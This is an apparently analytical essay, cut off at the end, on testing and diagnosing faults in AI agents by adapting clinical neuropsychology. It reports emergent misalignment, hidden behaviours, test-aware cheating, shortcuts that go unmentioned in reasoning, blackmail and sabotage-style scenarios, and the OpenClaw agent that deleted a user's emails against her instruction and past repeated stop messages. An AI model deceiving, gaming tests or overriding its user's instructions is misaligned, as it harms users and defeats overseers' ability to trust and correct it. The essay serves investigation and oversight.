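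Five patients were selectively worse at long-term than short-term consequences, and one showed the reverse. Six were selectively worse at social concepts than at long-term consequences, again with one reverse case. The reverse cases make it harder to attribute all the differences to one task being more difficult. Zahn and colleagues conclude that many such patients have lost some of their knowledge of appropriate behaviour, so their problem is not only a lack of self-control. Clinicians therefore shouldn't assume the knowledge is there, although a knowledge test can't show that its loss caused a particular lapse.

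An operator shouldn't assume that an agent's judgment is intact just because it can recite the relevant rule. An agent that deleted its logging code may know that the program will run faster but fail to foresee that nobody will be able to investigate the next fault. The operator could ask one copy of the agent about the deletion's immediate effects and another about its effects a month later. If only the second answer is poor, the agent may need help foreseeing later consequences more than a reminder of the rule.

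### Broad harm after narrow training

Further training can also cause lasting changes in a model's judgment. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model harmful in many unrelated situations. This can happen by accident. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* mentions a case at Anthropic in which a model became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on its training tasks.

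Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they gave the models 320 prompts designed to provoke insults, stereotypes or dangerous advice. They also asked them to choose between harmless and harmful intentions and to rate themselves. The average scores, where 0 is harmless and 1 is most harmful, were:

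| Version | Harmful replies | Stated intentions | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| After wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Retrained on correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Retrained on secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Comparing the model with the original makes the change obvious, even though the training data had little to do with the test prompts. Vaugrante and colleagues counted only the worst of ten replies to each prompt, so the scores overstate how harmful a typical reply would be. They scored the original models the same way, though, so the difference is real.

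Across 15 models, those that gave more harmful replies generally rated themselves as more harmful, with a correlation of 0.79. But after retraining on correct trivia, the models' stated intentions were almost back to normal, while their replies were still about six times as harmful as the original models'. An operator who only asked the repaired model about its intentions would greatly overestimate how well the repair had worked.

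*Misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful*, a post on the same work, leaves open whether the models were examining themselves or playing a harmful character that describes itself as harmful. The trivia models had learned to give wrong answers, so they may have called themselves harmful simply because that is the wrong answer for a model that used to call itself harmless. Asking them neutral questions with two possible answers would help test this.

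Self-reports are even less useful from models trained to hide something. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models that each have one of 14 concerning behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and don't admit to it when asked.

People also disagree about what narrow training does to a model. OpenAI found that the original o3-mini sometimes recalled its role as ChatGPT in its reasoning, while a version trained on bad data occasionally described itself as a "bad boy persona". OpenAI also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that corresponds to a misaligned character. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues instead that a model trained on insecure code had lost its assistant-like manner without gaining harmful aims. A judge model rated that model's replies to personal questions as far more likely than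 GPT-4o's to come from a human. This explanation fits Vaugrante's insecure-code models better than it fits the trivia models, which chose harmful intentions 92% of the time.

Tests of behaviour may detect such changes late. *Emergent misalignment evident in activations* describes an exploratory experiment on a small model. When bad examples made up 5% of the training data, the model's internal activations shifted 28% as far as they did when all the examples were bad. Judges reading its replies noticed nothing until the share reached at least 50%. The experiment needs repeating with other models and kinds of data, but an operator who has both versions of a model could treat such a shift as a reason to test its behaviour more thoroughly.

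An investigator who has the training data can also look for the examples that caused a change. The auditing agent in *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) inspects the data and questions both the original and the fine-tuned model before it judges whether the training was harmful. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the open model OLMo 2 7B began to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused during training on preferred and rejected answers. Goodfire identified the examples responsible, removed them and retrained the model, which significantly reduced the behaviour. This result is stronger evidence that those examples caused the behaviour than any comparison of the models before and after training alone.

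### Whether models have motives

Words such as "lazy" and "motivated" may suggest more human-like minds than models have. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* raises this objection to its own method. One part of a model might drive an action while another represents it as wrong. The underlying language model might also influence what the assistant does in ways the assistant character has no access to. If either is true, the question of what the assistant wanted may have no good answer, and one act of blackmail may be weak evidence about its character in general.

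*Propensity Inference* gives some empirical support to the sceptics. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated settings. Six of the twelve factors they varied, such as a threat to replace the model, should matter to an agent pursuing its own goals. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant text. The two groups explained unsanctioned behaviour about equally well. The researchers avoid calling the behaviour misaligned because that would imply it came from values different from people's, which was only one possible explanation.

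But models can also have orderly preferences. Jaipersaud and Creager asked Qwen2.5-32B which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms was more severe. A single ranking of the goals matched its answers for 99% of pairs, and a single ranking of the harms matched 98%. Together, the two scales explained over half of the variation in how it resolved new conflicts between a goal and a harm. This consistency would be unlikely if the model were just reacting to the wording of each prompt, though the evidence comes from one fairly old model making very simple choices.

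*If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes a compromise definition of a motive as any simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations. Kimi's laziness qualifies because it predicted what would happen when the researchers changed the number of errors. The prediction doesn't depend on whether anything in Kimi resembles a person's reluctance to work.

This seems the right standard for an operator, provided predictions based on the motive stay correct in new situations. Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles and was hard to stop with instructions, but it mostly stopped cheating when it played against a human. An operator who had only labelled it a cheat would have expected it to cheat against a human too.

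## When a test score misleads

A patient with a sound memory can still do badly on a memory test. Schulz and Scheuber list poor concentration, refusal to engage and deliberate underperformance among the possible reasons. Before neuropsychologists interpret a score, they therefore check its performance validity, meaning whether it reflects the ability the test measures. *American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology (AACN) 2021 consensus statement on validity assessment* (Sweet, Heilbronner and colleagues, 2021) supports checking every test result this way, for ordinary patients as well as for people in court cases. Operators need similar checks for agents, whose scores can be wrong in even more ways.

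### Scores below chance

*A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* describes a common check for malingering (faking or exaggerating an impairment) called the Test of Memory Malingering. The person looks at 50 line drawings, then sees each one beside a new drawing and picks the one they saw before. This is easier than it looks, so people who fake an impairment tend to do worse than patients who really have one. A score of 45 or less on the second round, or on a later retention round, raises suspicion.

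Someone who remembers nothing has to guess and gets about 25 right. The probability of getting *k* or fewer right by guessing is

P(*X* ≤ *k*) = Σ C(50, *i*) / 2⁵⁰, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*,

where C(50, *i*) is the number of ways to get exactly *i* answers right.

| Correct out of 50 | Probability of this score or lower by guessing |
|---|---|
| 20 | 10% |
| 18 | 3.2% |
| 17 | 1.6% |
| 15 | 0.33% |
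| 12 | 0.015% |

A score of 12 suggests that the person recognised many of the drawings and avoided them. *Towards Solving the Riddle of Forgetting in Functional Amnesia* interprets scores below 18 this way. It reports a patient who scored 26, 15 and 23 in three rounds. Guessing would produce scores like 26 and 23, but someone who guessed throughout would score 15 or lower in at least one of three rounds only about 1% of the time.

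A score near 25 doesn't show that an impairment is real. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, point out that many people who fake an impairment answer at random on purpose, so the test misses them.

The same calculation works for a model, but a score far below chance is weaker evidence of intent. The model may have misread the question as asking which item was new, or the answer key may be reversed. A model that always picks option A will also score 24% if A is correct for only 12 of the 50 items. The operator can rule out this bias toward one option by asking every question in both orders. Refusals and cut-off replies need a separate count, because a scoring program may mark them as wrong answers.

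The 50 items must also be different questions. An agent with a false memory of one event may give the same wrong answer in 50 runs of one question. It would score zero, but that would show only that the agent holds one false belief.

Two-choice questions are best for detecting scores too low to be explained by guessing. Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum (2020), in *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, recommend using the binomial distribution for tests with any number of options. On 20 questions with four options each, guessing gives five correct answers on average and a score of two or lower 9% of the time. Only a score of zero or one is unlikely enough to meet the usual 5% cut-off.

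A model can also underperform because it interprets its input as a request to do so. DeepSeek R1 misread the document about deployment consequences, described earlier, during a maths test, so its low score was poor evidence about its maths ability. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* offers a plausible explanation for the misreading. Details of a training environment usually matter to the task, so the model may have learned to treat a surprising document as something to act on.

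To check whether a document in the agent's context lowered its test score, the operator can rerun the test on some copies of the agent without the document and on others with an irrelevant document of the same length. If the score recovers in both groups, the document's content was lowering it. The operator can also give a third group the original document, with a sentence explaining that it is background and that the agent should do its best. Recovery in this group would suggest that the agent had misread the document, although a clear request for full effort might also override a motive for scoring low.

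### When a model recognises a test

People who work out what an experimenter expects may behave accordingly. The psychologist Martin Orne called the cues they pick up "demand characteristics". A model that recognises a safety test may likewise behave better than it would in deployment. Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes Gemini models that realised a scenario was testing for a particular bad action and then deliberately took it. Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated such scenarios as puzzles that called for an unconventional solution, or as simulations in which it should play along.

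A model can also think it is in a simulation when its actions have real effects. Mythos 5 did this in the 2026 incident described earlier, and strong evidence that its target was real didn't stop it in any of 25 reruns. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent is right when it believes it is being tested, or that the belief makes it more careful.

Researchers usually measure whether a model recognized a test by having another model read the transcript. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, for example, measures how often an automatic rater decides that the model knew it was in an evaluation. This method can miss suspicions that the model didn't write down. The rater can also make mistakes, so a person should check a sample of its decisions.

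Discarding the runs in which an agent mentions a test can leave a misleading rate of harm. Suppose an agent mentions a test in 80 of 200 runs and causes harm in 4 of those 80 (5%), compared with 24 of the other 120 (20%). Recognising the test may have made it more careful. But perhaps the agent mentions a test only when it stops to think about its situation, and the thinking prevents the harm. The 20% would then come from runs in which the agent thought less, and could overstate how often it causes harm in deployment.

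For a better comparison, the operator can change how realistic the scenario looks while keeping the agent's options the same, and compare all the runs in each version, whatever the agent wrote. If a more realistic version produces the same rate of harm, recognizing the test probably has little effect on the agent's behavior. Telling the agent that the situation is real may not help, since people rarely say so outside tests.

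Operators have an advantage over researchers here because they can start from the recorded context of a real incident. Up to the restored point, that context contains no accidental clues from a test designer that it is a test. Such clues are more likely to come afterwards, from simulated tools that reply too quickly or return implausible data, so the tools deserve the most attention.

### What silence in the reasoning is worth

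An agent's written reasoning can show that it recognised a test, remembered a rule or planned a shortcut. If none of these appears in the reasoning, the operator has to judge how likely the agent was to mention them, and training can change that likelihood.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.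 Dragan and Popa give this result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Anyone who had searched only for those words would have thought the model was improving, even if it was taking more shortcuts. Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126. Shortcuts the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while shortcuts it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46.

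In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the frequency of such words stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, though two runs aren't enough to estimate how large the effect would be in other models.

An admission in the reasoning is still useful evidence of a shortcut, but the lack of an admission is now weaker evidence that the agent didn't take one. Suppose an agent takes a shortcut in 20% of runs and never reports one it didn't take. If it fails to mention 11.2% of its shortcuts, a run with no mention has a 2.7% chance of containing one, and that chance rises to 8.3% if it fails to mention 36.4%.

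Operators can estimate their own agent's silence rate by leaving a file of test answers in its workspace, having the harness record whenever the agent opens it, and counting how often the agent uses the answers without mentioning them. The rate may differ for more serious misconduct, so an important conclusion should also rest on what the agent did. For a coding agent, that could mean running its code on tests it has never seen.

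Some models are better than others at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that in October 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored higher than any current model on CoTControl, a benchmark that measures this ability. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not yet exist. A model with this ability isn't necessarily hiding anything, but if its reasoning doesn't mention something, an operator should give that absence less weight.

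*If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that even a perfect yes-or-no detector for whatever investigators wanted to know about a model wouldn't fully replace reading its reasoning, because they read the reasoning partly to find out which questions to ask. The activation-reading tools described earlier can't yet replace the reasoning for this purpose.

### Human tests given to models

A clinical test comes with years of evidence about what its scores mean in people. Schulz and Scheuber cite an audit by Löhn and colleagues of 25 studies in which researchers gave psychological tests to language models. In most of the studies, the researchers had not checked whether the test works the same way in a model as in people, or whether the test was in the model's training text.

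A digit span score means something different for a model than for a person. A person asked to repeat six digits has to hold them in mind after hearing them, but a model still has them in its context, so its task is closer to copying from a page. An operator would learn very little from a perfect score about whether the agent will retrieve a rule from 100,000 tokens earlier.

Questionnaire scores can also mislead, because models have read so much about how people answer questionnaires. In 2025 Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 the 20 items of a clinical anxiety questionnaire. GPT-4 scored low when it saw only the items, high after a story about a traumatic event, and in between when a relaxation text followed the story. It may have entered a state resembling anxiety, or it may have given the answers that usually follow such a story in published text. Schulz and Scheuber call the second possibility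 the extrapolation explanation.

They tested it by asking three models from other developers what a person would score after reading the same texts. All three correctly predicted the direction and size of both changes. The original experiment therefore doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. An anxiety-like state remains possible, since it would produce the same answers.

When Schulz and Scheuber repeated the experiment on four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell further after the relaxation text than any forecast had predicted. They consider this drop a good starting point for studying what happens inside the model, but not evidence of a state. In their audit of 43 studies, described earlier, no study of text-trained models had used a test to rule out the extrapolation explanation.

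An agent might play a forgetful character because its context describes it as forgetful. If the operator pastes in an incident report that says "the agent suffered severe memory loss" and then tests the agent's memory, the report itself could lower the score. To check, the operator can give the same report to a copy that didn't go through the incident. If that copy becomes forgetful too, the description is enough to produce the deficit. Keeping the diagnosis out of the context is simpler.

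When the suspected cause is further training, Schulz and Scheuber recommend comparing the trained model with a "told copy", which is the model as it was before that training, given the training examples or a description of them in its context. If the told copy changes in the same way as the trained model, reading the material is enough to explain the result. If it doesn't, the training did something that reading could not. This second conclusion holds only if the copy can use such material on a separate task, because a small model might fail to use it at all.

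Operators can also check a test by damaging healthy copies of the agent in a known way, though this method is only a proposal so far. Deleting a fact from the context should lower the score on a memory test but not on a perception test. Blurring an image should do the reverse. If either change lowers both scores, the tests don't separate memory from perception.

### Familiar items and probes that leave traces

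Published tests can also mislead because a model may have seen the questions and answers in training. Comparing the affected agent with an identical copy doesn't solve this, because both have the same advantage, and it can hide a loss. Suppose the model knows 70% of the answers from training and has to remember the rest from its context. If its success on the rest falls from 90% to 60%, its total score falls only from 97% to 88%.

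The remedy is to write new items, or at least to rephrase the old ones and check whether the result holds. As in the memory tests, the questions should also be given to a copy that never received the information. If that copy scores well above 50% on a two-option test, either the wording of the items reveals the answers or the model had already learned them. More runs won't help, because the copy will have the same advantage each time.

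A test can also change the agent, so each question should go to a fresh copy. Feedback is a particular problem because it would stay in the model's context and help with later items. In the Test of Memory Malingering, the examiner tells people whether each answer was right, so an operator who borrows the test should leave that feedback out.

A long series of questions could exceed the context limit and trigger a compaction, which might remove the information under investigation. Separate copies of the agent can also affect one another if they share a memory file. One copy might write "I am being tested on deletion rules", and the next would read it. The operator should therefore restore both the context and the files before each question, and keep each test short enough to avoid a compaction.

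### Chance, ceilings and rare failures

A healthy agent will fail some tests by chance if it takes enough of them. With 20 independent tests and a cut-off that 5% of healthy agents miss, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

If a healthy agent has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent tests, an operator should expect about one low score. The agent has a 26% chance of failing at least two tests and a 1.6% chance of failing at least four. Scores on related tests tend to fall together, so several failures can be less surprising than these figures suggest. Running the whole set of tests on healthy copies of the agent shows how many failures are normal.

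Repeating the tests helps if the low scores come from variation between runs. If the agent must miss the cut-off in two independent rounds to fail a test, the chance of at least one false alarm across the 20 tests falls to about 5%. But healthy builds also have stable weak spots, and a build that is slightly below average at reading charts will fail the chart test again. The operator can avoid these false alarms by comparing the agent with an identical unaffected copy, which has the same weak spots.

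Tests that are too easy can hide a large loss. Suppose that an injury to the agent's memory lowers its log-odds of success by 1.5 on every item:

| Items | Before | After | Drop | Drop in standard errors, 100 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99.3% | 97.1% | 2.3 points | 1.2 |
| Hard | 73.1% | 37.8% | 35.4 points | 5.4 |

The loss is the same in both rows, but it barely shows on the easy items. They would need about 20 times as many runs to give equally strong evidence, so it is much more efficient to choose items on which the healthy copy succeeds about three quarters of the time. Items can also be too hard, since an agent that already failed nearly all of them can't score much lower.

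Rare failures need many runs. If an agent fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the runs leave plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 clean runs, an agent's true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day would fail about 100 of them. The operator would need about 30,000 clean runs to bring the upper limit on that rate down to 1 in 10,000.

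More runs lower this limit, but only for situations like those in the test. Repeated runs of one task provide less evidence than runs of different tasks. An operator with one recorded failure can save a lot of effort by restarting copies of the agent from just before that point, where the failure is probably much more common. The operator can use the failure rate measured there to check whether a repair works, but not to estimate how often the agent fails in normal use.

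Comparing an agent with more builds improves the chance of detecting a real deficit, but only up to a limit. Rittmo and McIntosh, in *The R package singcar*, calculate this chance, called power, for the Crawford–Howell test. With 16 controls, the power to detect a deficit of two standard deviations is 58%, and an unlimited number of controls would raise it only to 64%. *Assessment of visually guided reaching in prodromal Alzheimer’s disease*, a clinical study plan, describes high power as "inherently unachievable" in such comparisons unless the deficit is very large.

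The limit exists because nobody knows how well the patient would have scored before the injury. Someone who started one standard deviation above average and lost two now scores one below, which looks normal. Testing more controls improves the estimate of the average, but not of where this patient started.

Retesting can increase the power to detect a deficit, as it did for simulated patients in *Maximising the power of comparing single cases* (2007). The gain depends on how much of the spread in scores is measurement error. Suppose half of the variance between builds comes from random variation in the test. If the operator averages enough runs of every build to remove it, the deficit of 2 standard deviations becomes one of 2.8, and the maximum power rises from 64% to 88%. The rest of the variance reflects real differences between healthy builds, so more runs will not remove it.

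Comparing the agent with an identical unaffected copy avoids this limit. If there is no such copy, testers can follow Rittmo and McIntosh's recommendation to use several tasks that measure the same ability and give them on more than one occasion. A build that does poorly on four different memory tasks is more likely to have a memory fault than one that does poorly on the same task four times.

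## Two incidents worked through

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Anthropic later published the causes, so we can check which tests would have found them. In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta. Only part of that incident has a likely explanation.

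### Three faults in Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Sessions affected | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Those left at the default | Seemed less intelligent |
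| Old reasoning deleted on every turn | March 26 | April 10 | Those that had been idle for over an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | April 16 | April 20 | Those using the new prompt | Worse code |

The effort setting controls how long the model reasons. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly worse on most tasks.

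The second change was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for an edit are available on later turns. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back after an hour, so the session would resume faster. Instead, the software deleted it on every later turn and kept only the most recent block. The edits and commands stayed in the context, so the agent still had a record of what it had done, but not why.

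The third change was meant to make Opus 4.7 less wordy. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100.

Only the first two faults overlapped, from March 26 to April 7. From April 10 to April 16, the latest version had none of the three, so complaints from those six days would point to an outdated installation or some other cause.

Anthropic began investigating in early March but couldn't at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Its staff often used a different build from the public one. Two unrelated experiments also hid the deletion bug. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The bug had already passed code reviews and automated tests, and it appeared only in sessions that had sat idle. Anthropic took over a week to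 find its cause. It had tested the length limits for several weeks, but on too narrow a set of evaluations to show any harm.

### Tests that would have separated the faults

If an operator suspects the model, they can give it the same task directly through the API. Anthropic quickly confirmed that the API and the software serving the model were unaffected. The remaining possible causes were Claude Code's settings, its prompt and its handling of the conversation.

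The comparison needs matching settings. Claude Code sends its effort level to the API as a parameter, so a developer who called the API at medium effort might have seen the same decline and blamed the model.

All three changes were in the requests that Claude Code sent. The effort level was a parameter, the deletion was an instruction in a header, and the length limits were text in the system prompt. Someone who had saved a request from February could have compared it with one from a resumed session in late March and found the first two changes without running any tests. Such a comparison gives the investigator a short list of differences, though it doesn't show how much harm each one does.

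Reruns can then measure the harm. These predictions follow from Anthropic's description of the faults:

| Comparison | Lower effort | Deleted reasoning | Length limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| High effort against medium | Better at high | No difference | No difference |
| Session continued at once against one left idle for 70 minutes | No difference | Worse after the break | No difference |
| Prompt without the length limits against the full prompt | No difference | No difference | Better without them |

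Each fault affects a different row. For the period when two faults overlapped, the operator needs four groups of runs: high and medium effort, each with and without the break. Raising the effort alone might have improved a resumed session enough to look like a repair, even though the agent was still losing its reasons. All the runs have to use the public build, or the operator may miss the fault as Anthropic's staff did.

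An operator could test directly for the lost reasoning by having the agent choose a four-digit number in its reasoning and leave it out of its reply. Several turns later, the operator asks separate copies of the session for the number. The answers should all match if the copies still have the reasoning, and vary if they have lost it and must make a number up. Models pick some numbers more often than others, so the operator should also ask some copies that never chose one, for comparison. This test is only a proposal, but it is better than asking the agent why it made an earlier edit, because the agent might work out a plausible reason from the code.

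The deletion bug also left evidence outside the agent's behaviour. Providers store recently processed input, which makes it cheaper to send again. Because the bug kept changing the history, it no longer matched the stored copy, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Lower effort should have had the opposite effect, so a user whose agent became forgetful and more expensive at the same time had reason to suspect the history before the effort setting.

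Anthropic also gave the faulty code changes to its automated code reviewer afterwards. With access to all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6. This check is promising and easy to run, but Anthropic already knew which changes to hand over, and it doesn't report how often the reviewer flags harmless ones.

### How many runs a 3% drop takes

Anthropic found the harm from the length limits by removing lines from the system prompt and running a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The post doesn't specify the number of tasks or runs, or whether the 3% is relative or in percentage points.

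The standard error for two success rates, introduced earlier, gives an idea of the effort involved. The table shows how many runs would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. The success rates are assumptions:

| Success rate without and with the limits | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 90% and 87% | 1,800 of each version |
| 75% and 72% | 3,400 of each version |
| 50% and 47% | 4,400 of each version |
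| 75% and 72.75% (a relative drop of 3%) | 6,000 of each version |
| 75% and 72%, same tasks for both, with different results on 15% of them | 1,300 of each version |

With 500 independent runs of each version, a fall from 75% to 72% would have only a 19% chance of reaching significance. Weeks of testing without a visible regression are therefore weak evidence that a prompt change is harmless, unless the tests were very large. The easiest way to improve the test is to give both versions the same tasks, as in the last row, which removes most of the variation in difficulty.

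Anthropic also checked several evaluations, any one of which could easily show a small drop by chance. Chance is less likely because two models showed the same drop, though they are closely related and were given the same test. Anthropic removed the limits immediately, which was sensible even on uncertain evidence because the only downside was some longer answers.

According to Anthropic, the length limits caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt. An investigator can find a harmful combination by removing one line at a time from the full prompt, because the harm shrinks when any necessary part is removed. Adding each new line to the old prompt on its own would miss the combination.

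### A decline that began before the first fault

In the most detailed complaint, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, the user benvanik (2026) had Claude analyse 6,852 of his session logs. The agent read 6.6 files per edit up to February 12, 2.8 over the next three weeks, and 2.0 after March 8. Over the same periods, the share of its edits made to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to a third. It also broke naming rules that were still in its context, which looks more like a failure to apply instructions than a loss of memory.

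Most of the fall in reading came before March 4, so Anthropic's three changes can't explain it. The analysis attributes it to a drop in reasoning, estimated at about two thirds by late February, and links the worst period to an update that hid the reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that the update changed only the display. He named two other changes that could have affected reasoning. One was the lower default effort, and the other came with the launch of Opus 4.6 on February 9, when the model began setting the length of its own reasoning.

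The second of these fits the dates better, but the analyst replied that the problem persisted at maximum effort with that feature turned off. If so, neither setting fully explains his case.

A change in his own work is another possible cause. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time, and in early March he ran between five and more than ten, across ten projects. In the weekly figures, the number of files read per edit had already dropped from 21.8 to 6.3 by the first week of February, within what the analysis calls the good period. A measure that can fall by two thirds while the agent is working well probably depends a lot on the task. To rule out the effect of the task, he could have rerun a fixed set of January's tasks from the same starting files. He would also have needed the old model and the old version of Claude Code, because the launch changed both the model and how it reasoned.

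### Summer Yue's inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps. Yue's post about what it did to her email had close to 10 million views by early March, according to Fortune (2026). She had asked it to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) quotes her explanation that the same request had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger a compaction, and she said the agent lost the instruction.

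This is plausible. Wang and colleagues modelled their email experiment on the incident, and their agent usually deleted emails only after a compaction had dropped the rule. *Governance Decay* tests the same mechanism more cleanly. The model GLM-5.1 broke a rule in 60% of runs when the summary left it out, and in none when the researcher put the rule back into the same summary.

Which model writes the summary can matter more than which model acts on it. In *Governance Decay*, GLM broke rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's (15 runs each). An investigator in Yue's case would therefore want to know which model wrote the summary as well as what it contained.

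Her test inbox is a useful comparison, but it differed from her real inbox in more than size. She could fill a copy of the test inbox with harmless emails until it triggers a compaction. If the agent then starts deleting, the old emails in her real inbox weren't needed to cause the failure.

At least two other things could have contributed. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue told a commenter she had removed all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed some. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that the agent was already archiving old email in other accounts when she asked it to check this one "too". A summary could have extended the permission to archive to the new inbox, which would be a false memory rather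 than a missing one.

She could read the summary to see whether the rule was missing or distorted. To find out whether a leftover instruction mattered, she could run four groups of copies, one for each combination of the rule being present or missing in the summary and the instruction being present or missing in the files. If the agent deletes emails only when the rule is missing and the instruction is present, the failure required both conditions.

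The agent's later admission doesn't show whether it had retained the rule. Yue asked whether it remembered that she had told it not to act without approval, and it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Her question contained the rule, so an agent that had lost it could have given the same answer. An open question should have come first, as in the recall sequence described earlier. The agent also said it had saved a new rule about approval to its memory, so any test now would be of a changed agent unless she first restored the earlier files.

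### Why the stop messages failed

A lost instruction can explain why the deletions began, but Yue also sent new instructions during them. In the screenshot Willison describes, she asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands. One included a note to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" that wasn't on its keep list. Yue then ran to the computer and shut down the agent's processes.

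Wang and colleagues' experiment can't explain this part, because nobody in it told the agent to stop.

OpenClaw has an emergency stop that doesn't depend on the model. The harness checks each message against a list of words and ends the run if it finds a match. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the list had held only six words: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". The whole message had to match, so "stop" would have worked, but none of Yue's messages would have. The change added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything". OpenClaw (2026) also listed "do not do that" in its release notes of the same week. These additions closely match her three messages, so the developers probably had her case in mind.

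A message with no match goes into a queue. OpenClaw's *Command Queue* (2026), from that January, gives the default setting as "collect", which holds all messages until the current run ends and then passes them on together. With this setting, none of Yue's messages would have reached the model while it was deleting. The alternative, "steer", inserts messages into the run. An April release made "steer" the default, according to its notes (OpenClaw, 2026), and OpenClaw's FAQ now points to the queue setting to explain why bots seem to "ignore" rapid messages.

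There are three main explanations for the failure:

- **Not delivered during the run.** The harness held the messages back.
- **Delivered but ignored.** The messages were in the context but had no influence on the next decision, perhaps because long lists of emails surrounded them.
- **Outweighed by the task.** The model took the messages into account but treated finishing the clean-up as more important.

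The first seems the most likely. It follows from the documented default and fits Yue's first message, which was only a question. A model still working on the task could have answered the question and carried on, but Willison mentions no answer in his description of the screenshot. The evidence is still weak, because Yue may have changed the setting or used a version with a different default.

The following tests should distinguish between the three explanations. Each starts from copies of the agent restored to just before 6:00 pm and connected to a simulated inbox. The last two use steering, so that the message reaches the model.

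| Test | Not delivered | Delivered but ignored | Outweighed by the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the original transcript | Her messages come after the run's last command | They come between commands, and the reasoning doesn't mention them | They come between commands, and the reasoning gives grounds for carrying on |
| Mid-run, ask the agent to reply "blue" and carry on | No reply until the run ends | No reply | Replies and carries on |
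| Switch from collecting to steering, then send her messages | Deletions stop | Deletions continue | Deletions continue |
| Shorten the email lists around the message | Deletions stop | Deletions stop | Deletions continue |
| Add that stopping takes priority over the clean-up | Deletions stop | Deletions continue | Deletions stop |

Reading the transcript is the test that takes by far the least effort, and it might be enough. The "blue" request is the next most useful because it gives the agent no reason to resist. The last test also needs a control with an irrelevant sentence.

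The explanations can also be true together. Suppose the operator runs 40 copies under each condition and gets these results, all of which are invented:

| Condition | Runs with further deletions after the stop message |
|---|---|
| Collecting | 40 of 40 |
| Steering | 6 of 40 |
| Steering, with an irrelevant sentence added | 6 of 40 |
| Steering, with the priority sentence added | 1 of 40 |

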